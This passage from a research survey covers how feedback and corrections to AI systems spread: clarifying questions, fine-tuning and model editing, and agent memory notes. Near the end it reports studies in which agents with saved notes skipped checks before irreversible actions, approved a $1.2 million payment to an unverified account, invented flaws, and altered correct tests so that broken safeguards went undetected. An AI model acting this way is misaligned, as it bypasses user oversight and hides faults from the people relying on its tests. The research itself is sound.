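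The gap in use was much wider. Of the 29 participants, 27 (93%) answered clarifying questions when they had the chance, but only 13 (45%) opened the program viewer, and nine of them did not report trying any of the alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suspect that program browsing helped partly because people spent longer looking at the screen.

Participants were somewhat more confident in their results after answering questions (p = 0.07). But when Mayer and colleagues asked how far they would trust the learned program on other inputs, neither addition did better than the basic interface. A supervisor needs this kind of trust when a correction has to work on thousands of unread outputs. The result makes sense, since each question settled one visible case in a file the user already had open. The whole study also calls for caution, because more than 50 other people started it but didn't finish,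 and because the questions came from just ten variants, so the correct answer was sometimes not among the choices.

An informative question doesn't help if people answer it wrongly. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about kinds of input instead of asking for the correct output on a specific one. In one example, Alice wants to blur every face except hers in a photo collection. Her one edited photo also fits "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde". Socrates describes an imaginary photo of Alice with a smiling person who isn't blonde and a blonde person who isn't smiling, and asks who should stay unblurred. It scores each question by the share of candidate programs the question is guaranteed to eliminate, whatever the answer, minus a penalty for the question's complexity.

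Barnaby and colleagues had 18 computer science students answer both kinds of question. The students got 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions right and 64.1% of those that asked them to supply the output for a specific input. On the image tasks, accuracy on the second kind was below 58%, because the most informative photos tend to be crowded, which makes it easy to miss someone. A strict version space cannot recover from such mistakes.

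With error-free simulated answers, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks, while earlier methods found it in 76% to 86%. The intended program was always among the candidates, so the tests did not cover the "30 cm" problem. Most of the earlier methods' failures occurred because they were limited to a fixed pool of inputs. Once the remaining programs agreed on every input in the pool, those methods picked one at random, and it was often wrong on other inputs. Socrates can generate a question about an input that nobody has collected. For the letters, it could be "If an office writes the day first, how should its '7/9/2026' appear?" This works even if the system has not yet processed a British letter, provided it can represent offices in some way.

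### When a language model should ask

An assistant that has just received a correction could ask one question of this kind before it changes anything else. Whether it should depends on the stakes as well as its uncertainty. Suppose it is 90% sure that every office writes the month first. If it applies the correction immediately, there is a 10% chance that it will misdate as many as 800 letters, so the expected number of misdated letters is up to 80. The supervisor could answer a question in perhaps a minute. If only eight letters were British, the expected number would be less than one, and the question might not be worth the interruption. Yet the entropy of the answer is 0.47 bits in both cases. Entropy is a good guide to which question to ask, but the decision to ask must also account for how many outputs are at risk and how bad each error would be. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM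 Agents with Information Gain* (2026) raises a related concern that agents that use tools may be unable to undo a premature action.

Models do not make this trade-off reliably. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several clarification benchmarks. On ClarifyMT-Bench, all ten language models tested asked too few clarifying questions, and this got worse as conversations went on. On Noisy-ToolBench, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

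*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents underspecified instructions for managing software infrastructure. DeepSeek-v4 asked the user a question in 1.7% of runs, while Anthropic's Haiku did so in up to 44.5%. The rate also depended on the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in one setup and 10.5% in another, where it more often stopped after a dry run without asking. When the instruction didn't say which item to act on, agents could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant.

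A correction rarely leaves such an obvious gap. "Change this to March 4, 2026" is a complete instruction for that letter, but it leaves out whether the change applies to other outputs, and nothing in the edit makes that omission obvious. These rates may therefore overstate how often the same agents would ask how far a correction should apply.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that telling a model to ask more does not solve the problem, because prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead train models with two separate rewards. One gives credit for a question if the user's reply makes the right answer more likely, and the other teaches the model to ask only when the request is ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that users can't answer every question, and that unnecessary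 questions bring in irrelevant material that can cancel out the benefit of asking. It is reasonable to expect a supervisor to answer one good question per correction, but a question for every output would bring back the workload that propagation is supposed to remove.

### The same correction in six forms

The supervisor also has to decide how to express the correction. The table shows six ways of correcting the dates.

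| Form | What the supervisor does | Effort | What stays ambiguous | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited output | Retypes the date in one letter | Low: the letter needed fixing anyway | The rule behind the change, and its scope | The system learns a coincidence in the edited letter |
| Label | Marks a date as wrong | Very low each time, but many labels needed | What is wrong, and what would be right | The system relies on something that merely goes along with the label |
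| Demonstration | Looks up the sender's office, then retypes the date | Moderate: every step has to be performed | Which steps mattered | The system copies accidental steps |
| Marked fragment | Strikes out "read the month first" in the learned rule | Low per mark, but requires reading the rule | What should replace the fragment | Many rounds, and a wrong rule accepted at the end |
| Rule in words | Writes "use the order of the sender's office" | One sentence, once the supervisor knows the pattern | What the words cover | A vague phrase, or a condition lost on the way |
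| Edited procedure | Adds a step that looks up the office | High: requires some programming | Little, if the system follows the procedure | Later learning undoes the edit |

The demonstration can give the system evidence that the edited letter alone does not contain. If the system records the supervisor checking the office's address before retyping the date, it has evidence that the office matters.

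### What examples cannot exclude

Edited outputs, labels on outputs and answers about specific inputs all tell the system what a program should produce. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) proved that such information cannot exclude certain programs, however much of it the user provides. If a program contains an operation the user doesn't want but gives the same output as the intended program on every input, no example can eliminate that program, because its output is never wrong. Such programs are easy to construct. For example, reversing a list twice returns the original list, and taking the smallest item from a list of one returns that item.

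This result is harmless for the letters, because the rule, though clumsy, produces the right date in every one. The clumsiness matters when people also care how the system gets its output. For example, a programmer who has to read and maintain the code has good reason to object to a pointless double reversal.

Peleg and colleagues therefore let programmers mark parts of a proposed program to keep or remove. They randomly divided 32 developers into three groups, who could give examples only, marks only, or both. On three tasks, the median time per round was 71 to 168 seconds with examples and 50 to 61 seconds with marks. But people who used marks needed more rounds, with medians of 8 to 15 compared with 2 to 4, and the total time did not differ significantly. Their final programs were also less often correct:

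| Task | Examples only | Marks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each number occurs | 100% | 78% | 90% |
| Count the non-empty lines | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Find the most frequent word | 90% | 87% | 80% |

These percentages cover only finished sessions, 7 to 11 per cell, so a single participant can move a figure by ten points or more. The theoretical problem did occur in practice. On two of the tasks, most or all of the participants who could give only examples accepted a program with unnecessary parts, and one said about some functions that kept coming back, "I just wanted to shake it".

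An expert who already knew the target program reached it fastest by giving examples, after seeing two to six candidate programs on each of 14 tasks. With marks alone, the expert had to see as many as 14 candidates. A well-chosen example can eliminate many programs at once, but choosing it requires understanding what is wrong with the current program, and a supervisor who understands that could often just state the problem.

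### Corrections in words

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lets people do this with image classifiers. It shows the user pictures from one category, with those the classifier got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." For example, if a classifier meant to tell squares from ovals misclassifies red squares because it may have learned to go by color, the user would type "red".

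CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, then sorts a set of held-out pictures into those that match the phrase and those that do not. Clarify displays both groups, along with a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates errors from correct results, and the user can try other phrases. Finally, the system uses the phrase to split the training pictures of that category into a matching set $D_{>}$ and a non-matching set $D_{<}$, and retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimize

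$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(D_{>}),\,\mathcal{L}(D_{<})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on a set. Since only the worse of the two losses counts, the classifier can't do well by succeeding on blue squares and failing on red ones.

In one study, 26 non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset giving corrections that were a few words long. One dataset contained land birds and water birds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird. After the corrections, accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds on land, averaged 69.8%. The best of the ordinary retraining methods that Lee and colleagues tried, which used only the category labels, reached 63.4%. On a dataset of celebrity faces sorted by hair color, the corresponding figures were 83.7% and 65.8%.

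The averages use each participant's best phrase, which Lee and colleagues identified by measuring the retrained model's accuracy on the worst group. A supervisor who doesn't know the groups in advance could not choose a phrase that way. The improvement also came with a drop in average accuracy on the bird pictures, from 96.0% to 84.1%. The drop was much smaller when the researchers themselves used Clarify on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found 31 systematic errors, including a failure to recognize sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised accuracy on the affected pictures from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2%.

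Clarify's most useful idea may be that it shows users what a correction covers before any retraining. The phrase "red" applies to whatever CLIP scores as similar enough to "red", which may not be what the user had in mind, but the user can see the resulting split. A letter-writing system could likewise list the letters a new rule would change. Clarify still depends on the user noticing a pattern that fits in a short phrase. Some participants noticed only large, conspicuous objects, and others wrote unhelpful phrases such as "birds".

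When people correct a language model in words, the scope of the correction is usually harder to see. *Decision Context* (2026) lists three difficulties with corrections made in conversation. Later corrections replace earlier ones, the system has to preserve conditions such as "for enterprise clients", and a complaint about one subject may or may not apply to others. *The Memory Trap* (2026) shows that if an agent records a lesson without its context and then follows the note exactly, it will apply the lesson everywhere. In the simplest case, its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of situations that differ from the original one.

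Specific statements also seem to work better than general advice. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a language model played puzzle-like games and sometimes misread evidence it already had. A note stating the fact it had missed made its next step more likely to match that of a successful play, while five sentences of advice to check its work did not. But a correction can fix the next output without noticeably improving later ones. Over whole games, a package that combined such notes with other aids raised the mean score only from 18.84 to 19.19, well within the margin of error.

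### Editing the learned procedure

The most direct form of correction is to change what the system has learned. Some early programming-by-demonstration systems let users edit the finished program, but a later demonstration could undo the edit. Suppose a user demonstrates two steps, swaps them in the learned procedure, and later demonstrates something else. A learner that refits all the demonstrations will put the steps back in their original order, because the old demonstrations contradict the swap.

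Oblinger, Castelli and Bergman (2005), in *Augmentation-Based Learning*, prevent this by giving edits priority. After an edit, the learner keeps only those stretches of the earlier demonstrations that still agree with the edited procedure. From then on, it can add to the procedure but never take anything away. If $N$ and $E$ are the steps and the connections between them before a new demonstration, and $N'$ and $E'$ are those afterwards, then

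$$N\subseteq N' \quad\text{and}\quad E\subseteq E'$$

New demonstrations can still add loops and branches around the edited part. The guarantee covers bad edits too, so a mistaken step stays in the procedure until somebody removes it by hand. The method also needs a procedure that people can read, and Oblinger and colleagues assume that anyone editing it knows a little programming.

A language model's weights contain no such list of steps. The nearest equivalent is the notes that some agents keep between conversations, and editing those notes also helps. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had accepted a claim to please the user and written it into their notes. When the user only retracted the claim in conversation, the failure rate on later tasks in the same domain fell only slightly, from 36.3% to 33.6% for one agent and from 37.9% to 35.1% for another. Two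 turns of explicitly editing the notes brought the rates below 30.0% and 32.6%. A single strong instruction when the agents wrote their notes worked about as well, with rates of 29.3% and 29.9%.

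## Storing a correction in a language model without applying it everywhere

By default, a language model remembers nothing from earlier conversations, so a correction lasts only if something stores it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies feedback given in words by when it takes effect and how long it lasts. If a user points out an error in step 3 while a model is working, the remark changes only that attempt. If a developer turns a similar judgment into training data, it changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and so affects every later conversation. Notes that an agent saves and rereads fall between these two cases.

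The choice of storage also affects which outputs a correction reaches and how easily a supervisor can take it back.

| Storage | How it works | What sets the scope | How to undo it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or saved notes | The model reads the correction before it answers | The wording, and how the model interprets it | Delete the line | The model ignores the rule, or follows it where it doesn't belong |
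| Preference inferred from edits | A model describes the preference behind an edit and retrieves it for similar tasks | The measure of similarity | Delete the entry | Two tasks look alike but need different treatment |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on examples adjusts the weights | The choice of examples | Remove the added weights if they are separate; otherwise restore an old copy | Answers to unrelated prompts change too |
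| Direct weight edit | An algorithm calculates a small change that produces the new answer | Mostly the algorithm's built-in tendencies | Restore the old weights | Other questions about the same subject get the new answer |

### One sentence of feedback, in the prompt or in the weights

In *RLVF*, Stephan and colleagues measured overgeneralization by testing 100 pieces of feedback, one at a time, on a language model. They wrote half of them and had GPT-4 write the rest. Each piece applied only in some situations. One piece was an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope for that feedback, and "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is out of scope. The researchers also used near-scope prompts, such as "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?", which resemble in-scope prompts but should get the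 same answer as before the feedback.

The simplest method was to put the feedback in the prompt and tell the model to apply it only where relevant. Stephan and colleagues compared this with several kinds of fine-tuning, including their own method, C3PO, which turns the one sentence of feedback into a training set:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts that the feedback might concern, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category.
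2. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection.
3. The model answers all the prompts without seeing the feedback.
4. For in-scope prompts only, the model revises its answer to follow the feedback. The revised answer $y^+$ and the original $y^-$ form a preference pair.
5. For all other prompts, the original answer becomes an example of behavior to preserve.

C3PO then trains on both kinds of data at once:

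$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}})+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}})+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

The last two terms are ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce a given text, here its own old answer. The first is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$, a model $\pi$ in training and the original model $\pi_0$, its loss on one pair is

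$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Nothing in it concerns any other prompt, which is why C3PO needs the other two terms.

The in-scope score in the table below measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback than the old ones did, and can range from −1 to 1. The out-of-scope score is the average size of the change, in either direction, on near-scope and unrelated prompts. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the out-of-scope score.

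| Method | In scope (higher is better) | Out of scope (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about relevance | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Same, plus examples of behavior to preserve | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
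| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt produced the best compliance, but it changed answers that should have stayed the same, even though the prompt told the model to be selective. Compared with this method, making the model reason about relevance first halved the unwanted changes but lowered compliance by about 40%, while C3PO reduced the unwanted changes by 70% and lowered compliance by about a sixth. The overall score weights the two errors equally, which is arbitrary, but C3PO scores highest under a fairly wide range of weights. Putting the feedback in the prompt scores higher if compliance counts more than about three times as much as avoiding unwanted changes, and fine-tuning with examples of behavior to preserve scores higher only if avoiding unwanted changes counts more than about eleven times as much as compliance.

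GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts for both training and testing, so the scores measure how well the model learned the scope set by those prompts, which may not match the scope a supervisor intended. In the letters example, C3PO would protect the British dates only if GPT-4's prompts included offices that write the day first. The supervisor could supply that example, but only if they remembered the British office.

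C3PO stores each piece of feedback as a small set of additional weights, so a developer can remove a piece of feedback by leaving out its weights. In a first test with ten pairs of feedback, adding the two sets of weights together worked about as well as using each alone.

The scores are dated because the model was Mistral 7B, a small model that today's systems have long surpassed. But the link between following a preference and overapplying it has persisted. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave out a user's stored preferences in messages to third parties, where social or institutional norms may make them inappropriate. For example, a user who likes jokes may not want any in a letter to a court. Models that followed preferences more closely also misapplied them more often, and neither better reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem.

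### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a training method that needs fewer than ten texts written or edited by the user. Ordinary fine-tuning on so few texts tends to overfit, which means the model learns them too closely and does badly on new ones. DITTO gets more out of each example by assuming that the user's text is better than anything the model would write for the same prompt.

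After a little ordinary fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each of the user's prompts, and DITTO pairs each answer with the user's own text as the preferred one. It trains on these pairs with DPO, has the improved model write new answers, and repeats. With seven texts, ten answers to each and four rounds, this gives 280 comparisons without further work from the user. If $D_E$ is the user's texts and $D_t$ the model's answers in round $t$, DITTO assumes the ranking

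$$D_E\succeq D_t\succeq D_{t-1}\succeq\dots\succeq D_0$$

In each batch, 70% of the comparisons are between the user's texts and the latest answers, 20% are between the user's texts and older answers, and 10% are between newer and older answers. The last kind relies on the model improving every round. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually does, but they cannot guarantee it.

In DITTO's user study, 16 people each wrote or edited four example emails, then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO, running on Mistral 7B, won 68.8% of its comparisons, while ordinary fine-tuning won 55.5%. GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, won 51.6% when it had the examples in its prompt and 46.9% when participants wrote their own instructions. At least in 2024, then, four examples conveyed a writing style better than users' descriptions of it.

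DITTO has no counterpart to C3PO's examples of behavior to preserve, so its corrections in effect apply to everything the adapted model writes. Someone who trains a model on four informal emails has no way to exempt a legal notice except by using another model to write it. DITTO's tests covered only more writing in the same person's style. Training for more than about six rounds also made the results worse, probably through overfitting.

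### From a user's edits to a preference

People who use a writing assistant already edit its drafts, so providing these corrections takes no extra effort. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov et al., 2024) proposes PRELUDE, a framework in which an agent tries to infer the preference behind each edit. Its algorithm, CIPHER, has a language model describe that preference in words and saves the description with the context of the edit. For a new task, CIPHER finds the most similar past contexts, combines their saved preferences into one description and adds it to the prompt. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and users can read and delete saved preferences.

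Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on writing summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The source articles came from several domains, and the simulated user had different hidden preferences for each. The agent did not know which domain an article belonged to, so it had to infer both the preferences and where they applied. CIPHER outperformed the methods they compared it with, but they left tests with real users for future work.

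How well CIPHER works depends on its measure of similarity. *PairPref* (2026) notes that a stored preference can concern the right topic but not suit the task. The American and British letters may differ only in the sender's address, so a search for similar texts would probably retrieve the month-first preference for both.

With enough edits, a developer can fine-tune the model on them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what a model can learn from the three kinds of feedback in each edit. The edited text is an example to imitate, the original and edited texts form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a quantity the model can learn to reduce.

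Imitation depends on how thorough the user is. Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\pi^*$ the ideal distribution and $q\circ\pi$ the distribution after the user has edited. If an edit produces the best response with probability at least $\gamma$, then under Misra and colleagues' assumptions

$$\lVert q\circ\pi-\pi^*\rVert\le(1-\gamma)\,\lVert\pi-\pi^*\rVert$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.3, the edited texts can still be 70% as far from the ideal as the originals were. A model that imitates them perfectly will have the same gap, no matter how many edits it is trained on. Preference learning avoids this problem because even a partial edit shows which direction is better, but it needs data that covers the relevant range of responses. Learning from cost works best when the cost follows a simple pattern.

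The experiments compared a thorough simulated editor that enforced every hidden preference with a partial one that enforced only some of them each time. The table shows how much editing the trained models' texts still needed from a thorough editor, as a fraction of the texts' length.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
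|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did worse when the editor only partly corrected the summaries. The theory doesn't explain why training on preference pairs from a thorough editor made summaries worse than no training at all. Part of the reason may be that models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Switching keeps all three trained models and mostly uses the one whose texts have needed the least editing so far, while occasionally trying the others. It was the safest choice by a tiny margin.

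Because learning from the size of an edit was hard to implement, Misra and colleagues did not test it. It also discards a lot of information, since moving a date to the right month can take as many keystrokes as restyling it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to numerical rewards in general in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*. The comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both be converted to a score of 0.8, so they train the model on the comments themselves.

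Two features of these experiments limit what they imply for a supervisor with a handful of corrections. The training sets contained 10,000 to 20,000 examples. The simulated user also saw every response, so leaving one unchanged meant approving it, whereas a letter may be unchanged because nobody has opened it.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Model editing aims to change a single answer without thousands of examples. Its two main standards correspond to the two ways of missing a correction's scope. Generality is the share of rephrased questions that get the corrected answer, and low generality means undergeneralization. Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same, and low locality means overgeneralization. If $f$ is the original model, $f'$ the edited one and $Y$ the set of acceptable answers to a question,

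$$\text{generality}=\Pr\left[f'(x')\in Y\right],\qquad \text{locality}=\Pr\left[f'(u)=f(u)\right]$$

where $x'$ is a rephrasing of the corrected question and $u$ is an unrelated question.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, explain why an edit cannot guarantee either. Infinitely many models give the new answer to the edited question, and they may differ on everything else. This is the version space problem again, with whole models in place of text-editing programs. The editing algorithm's tendencies determine which of these models it produces.

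MEMIT, a widely used editing algorithm, can cause a model to give a corrected answer to the wrong questions. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in "the UK's prime minister is Boris Johnson". It finds the layers where the model looks up facts about the subject, calculates an internal signal that would lead to the new answer, and adjusts those layers to produce that signal whenever the subject comes up. The designers intended the model to give the new answer only to this question about the UK, but the same adjustment can also teach it to say "Boris Johnson" whenever someone mentions the UK. When Ye and colleagues asked edited models about a different property of the same subject, the models rated the new answer above the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before the edit.

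Much of this may come from an overlooked setting, the learning rate, which controls the size of each step in the calculation. MEMIT and most of its successors use a high rate. The edited fact comes out right at either a high or a low rate, but a high one pushes the model's internal signals far outside their normal range. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.01 limited the spillover better than an elaborate method designed for that purpose.

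An edit should also change answers that follow from it. Researchers had long considered this very difficult, but they usually tested it by having the model complete a bare sentence. Ye and colleagues instead asked questions in an ordinary chat. After edits with ROME, an algorithm related to MEMIT, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 55 to 66 out of 100 on questions that combined the new fact with another one. Unedited models scored 3 to 6. The results were close to all-or-nothing, with one edited model getting the top mark on 57% of questions and zero on 24%. When that model was right, it usually worked through the two facts in order. These results are encouraging, but the spillover figures still come from sentence completion, so it isn't clear how much spillover would occur in a chat.

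Some corrections have more than one acceptable answer. A supervisor may think that most British customers would prefer "7 September" but that "September 7" is fine too. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) observe in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* that an ordinary edit makes the model too certain of one answer, suppresses the others, and spreads that false certainty to related questions. Their editor, SoftEdit, takes a list of answers with probabilities, which can come from the votes of several annotators. It trains the model to give each answer with its intended probability and to keep the same proportions on similar questions. It also trains the model to strongly favor an answer when the prompt states it outright.

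SoftEdit leaves the original weights in place and saves a small weight change for each correction, with a numerical summary of the question. When a new question arrives, SoftEdit finds the closest saved question. If the two are close enough and a small language model classifies them as paraphrases, SoftEdit applies the saved weight change for that answer only. A supervisor could undo a correction by deleting its entry.

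The next table shows how several editing methods scored on the standard measures after they were used to correct Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to 8,326 questions. AlphaEdit makes targeted changes to the weights, while GRACE stores adjustments to the model's internal activity and applies them only when a new input closely matches a corrected one.

| Editor | Corrected questions right | Rephrasings right (generality) | Unrelated answers unchanged (locality) |
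|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 86% | 25% |
| AlphaEdit | 69% | 44% | 25% |
| GRACE | 34% | 21% | 96% |
| SoftEdit | 98% | 94% | 76% |

GRACE protected unrelated answers mostly because it changed little at all, while fine-tuning spread the corrections to rephrasings but also changed three-quarters of the unrelated answers. SoftEdit did far better on both rephrasings and unrelated answers, although it still changed about a quarter of the latter. Questions that resemble the corrected one but have a different distribution of answers remained hard. On a scale from 0 to 1, SoftEdit's probabilities matched the intended ones at 0.70 to 0.73 for rephrasings, but only at 0.47 to 0.52 for these similar questions. When Qiu and colleagues made corrections one after another, the editors that change the model's own weights began to damage the model after a few hundred corrections.

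### Notes that agents keep

Saved notes are easy to read and delete, but agents don't reliably follow them. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) gave 16 systems paired tests on 1,000 preferences. In each pair, the system had to recall a preference in one test and apply it in the other, where it should affect the answer. Systems often recalled a preference but failed to apply it, especially when it concerned health or therapy.

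Zhou and colleagues found the same gap in coding agents. They took 29 checks from one user's past corrections and tested six models on new tasks. Without any record of the corrections, the agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks. Retrieving past corrections from Mem0, a memory system, raised this to 42.5%, and putting all the rules in the prompt raised it to 55.0%. Showing only the relevant rules was no better, at 54.0%. Compliance reached 70.1% when each relevant rule came with explicit criteria for where it applied and what counted as a violation, and a checker applied those criteria while the agent worked.

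Their system, TellOnce, creates such rules from conversation. It records the behavior the user wants, its scope, its conditions and its exceptions. If the scope is unclear, the rule stays inactive. Before TellOnce activates an automatic check, a language model writes examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a second model call has to label them correctly without seeing the answers. The examples that fall outside the rule serve much the same purpose as C3PO's near-scope prompts. TellOnce removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.

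On ClawArena, a benchmark with simulated users, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce and 73.6% with the best competing memory system. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was still 68.8%. These figures count only violations of preferences that applied, so they give little information about whether agents also followed rules where they didn't apply.

*OP-Bench* (2026) points out that older tests of agent memory also overlooked excessive personalization, so a system could score well by using every preference it remembered. Several 2026 benchmarks measure both overuse and underuse of memory. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a model decides sensibly when and how to use a preference, and *MemCalib* (2026) scores the two errors separately for each remembered item.

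In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and colleagues had agents do 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then saved a note about the session. The researchers gave these notes to agents in new sessions and tested them on simulated high-stakes tasks that called for a check before an irreversible action. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding, although all the notes came from coding sessions.

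An agent can lose the context when it writes a note, but Liang and colleagues found that it can also overgeneralize from a record that keeps the context. With the letters, it might note that month-first dates are for an American office and still use them in British letters. Across five Claude models, 93% of 599 notes were rated broader than the user's instruction by an automated rater. The user's words set no clear limit, so an agent could fairly read them as a standing rule for routine chores. But one agent approved a $1.2 million payment to an unverified account, which few people would take those words to cover.

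Saving the full conversation usually did less harm than saving a note. Transcripts alone still raised the rate of unsafe actions to 10–60% for the same two models. They did about as much harm as notes when one bad item was hidden in a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed. Reading the notes is not a reliable safeguard, because how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely.

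Correcting an agent's tone caused similar problems. Some users complained that uncritical feedback had missed their mistakes. After saving notes about these complaints, Opus 4.7 reported nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests. The code was correct, so updating the tests was the proper fix, and the agents' notes recorded it as a procedure. Liang and colleagues then gave the agents correct tests that had detected broken safeguards. With notes from ten earlier repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test in 82% of cases so that the fault went undetected, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with full transcripts. The agents usually changed the expected result to match the faulty one. If someone later repaired the safeguard, the altered test would report the repair as an error.

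## How a faulty correction spreads

A faulty correction can spread in three ways. The system can apply one wrong rule to many outputs. A person can make a series of corrections that each improve the outputs on the screen but leave the rest no better or make them worse. A wrong output can also become part of the input to later work and cause more errors.

### One wrong rule, many outputs

The month-first rule applies to all 800 British letters but puts a false date in only some of them. Suppose the letters' dates are spread evenly over a 365-day year, and the system leaves a date unchanged if it is invalid when read month-first.

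| Date in the British letter | Days in the year | Letters | Result of the month-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 13 or later, as in "25/12/2026" | 221 | about 484 | No such month, so the date stays as it was |
| Day 1 to 12, different from the month, as in "7/9/2026" | 132 | about 289 | A false date that looks normal |
| Day equal to the month, as in "5/5/2026" | 12 | about 26 | The right date |

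About 289 customers get a false date, and all of their letters date from the first twelve days of a month. A supervisor who happened to open only British letters from after the twelfth would find no false dates, no matter how many they opened.

The 484 impossible dates are a useful warning because the system can report them. But if the supervisor corrects one, the system may adopt the fifth rule, which reads the day first only when the first number is above 12. The reports would then stop, and the 289 false dates would remain unchanged.

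Automatic checks on a rule that a system applies widely often leave only the errors they can't detect. In *Writing Reusable Code Feedback at Scale with Mixed-Initiative Program Synthesis*, Head, Glassman and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem with two tools for a programming course with up to 1,500 students.

In the first tool, FixPropagator, a teacher repairs one student's faulty program and writes a comment for the student. The system derives several code changes from that repair, some more general than others, and tries each on the other students' programs. If a changed program passes all the tests for the exercise, FixPropagator suggests the change and the comment to the teacher, who can accept or edit them.

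Eight teachers used FixPropagator for 30 minutes each, but a technical fault left usable data for only six. These six repaired a median of 10 programs from scratch and another 3 by editing a suggested repair. The system then repaired a median of 201 programs, or roughly 15 for each correction, counting those it finished up to 40 minutes after the session. The teachers accepted a median of only 17 suggested repairs without changes, so the tests were probably the only check on most of the 201.

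Comments carried over less well than repairs. Teachers reused a median of 11 comments unchanged and had to edit 6, whereas they reused a median of 17 repairs unchanged and had to edit 3. FixPropagator suggested a repair only if it passed the tests, but it had no similar check for comments. One teacher had written, "Your starting value of z should be a function, not an int", which makes no sense to a student whose program has no z.

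The second tool, MistakeBrowser, learns from the repairs that students made to their own programs. It groups the programs that the same change would fix, so that a teacher can write one comment for the whole group. Nine teachers reviewed these groups and, on average, judged 19% of the repairs to be poor, even though every repair had passed the tests.

Some of the poor repairs were only bad in style. In one case the system inserted a correct check directly above the student's faulty one, so the program returned the right answer before it reached the fault. A hint based on that repair would have led the student to add a line when the problem was in the line below.

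Other repairs were wrong. One exercise asked for a function that multiplies the first $n$ terms of a sequence:

$$\text{term}(1)\times\text{term}(2)\times\dots\times\text{term}(n)$$

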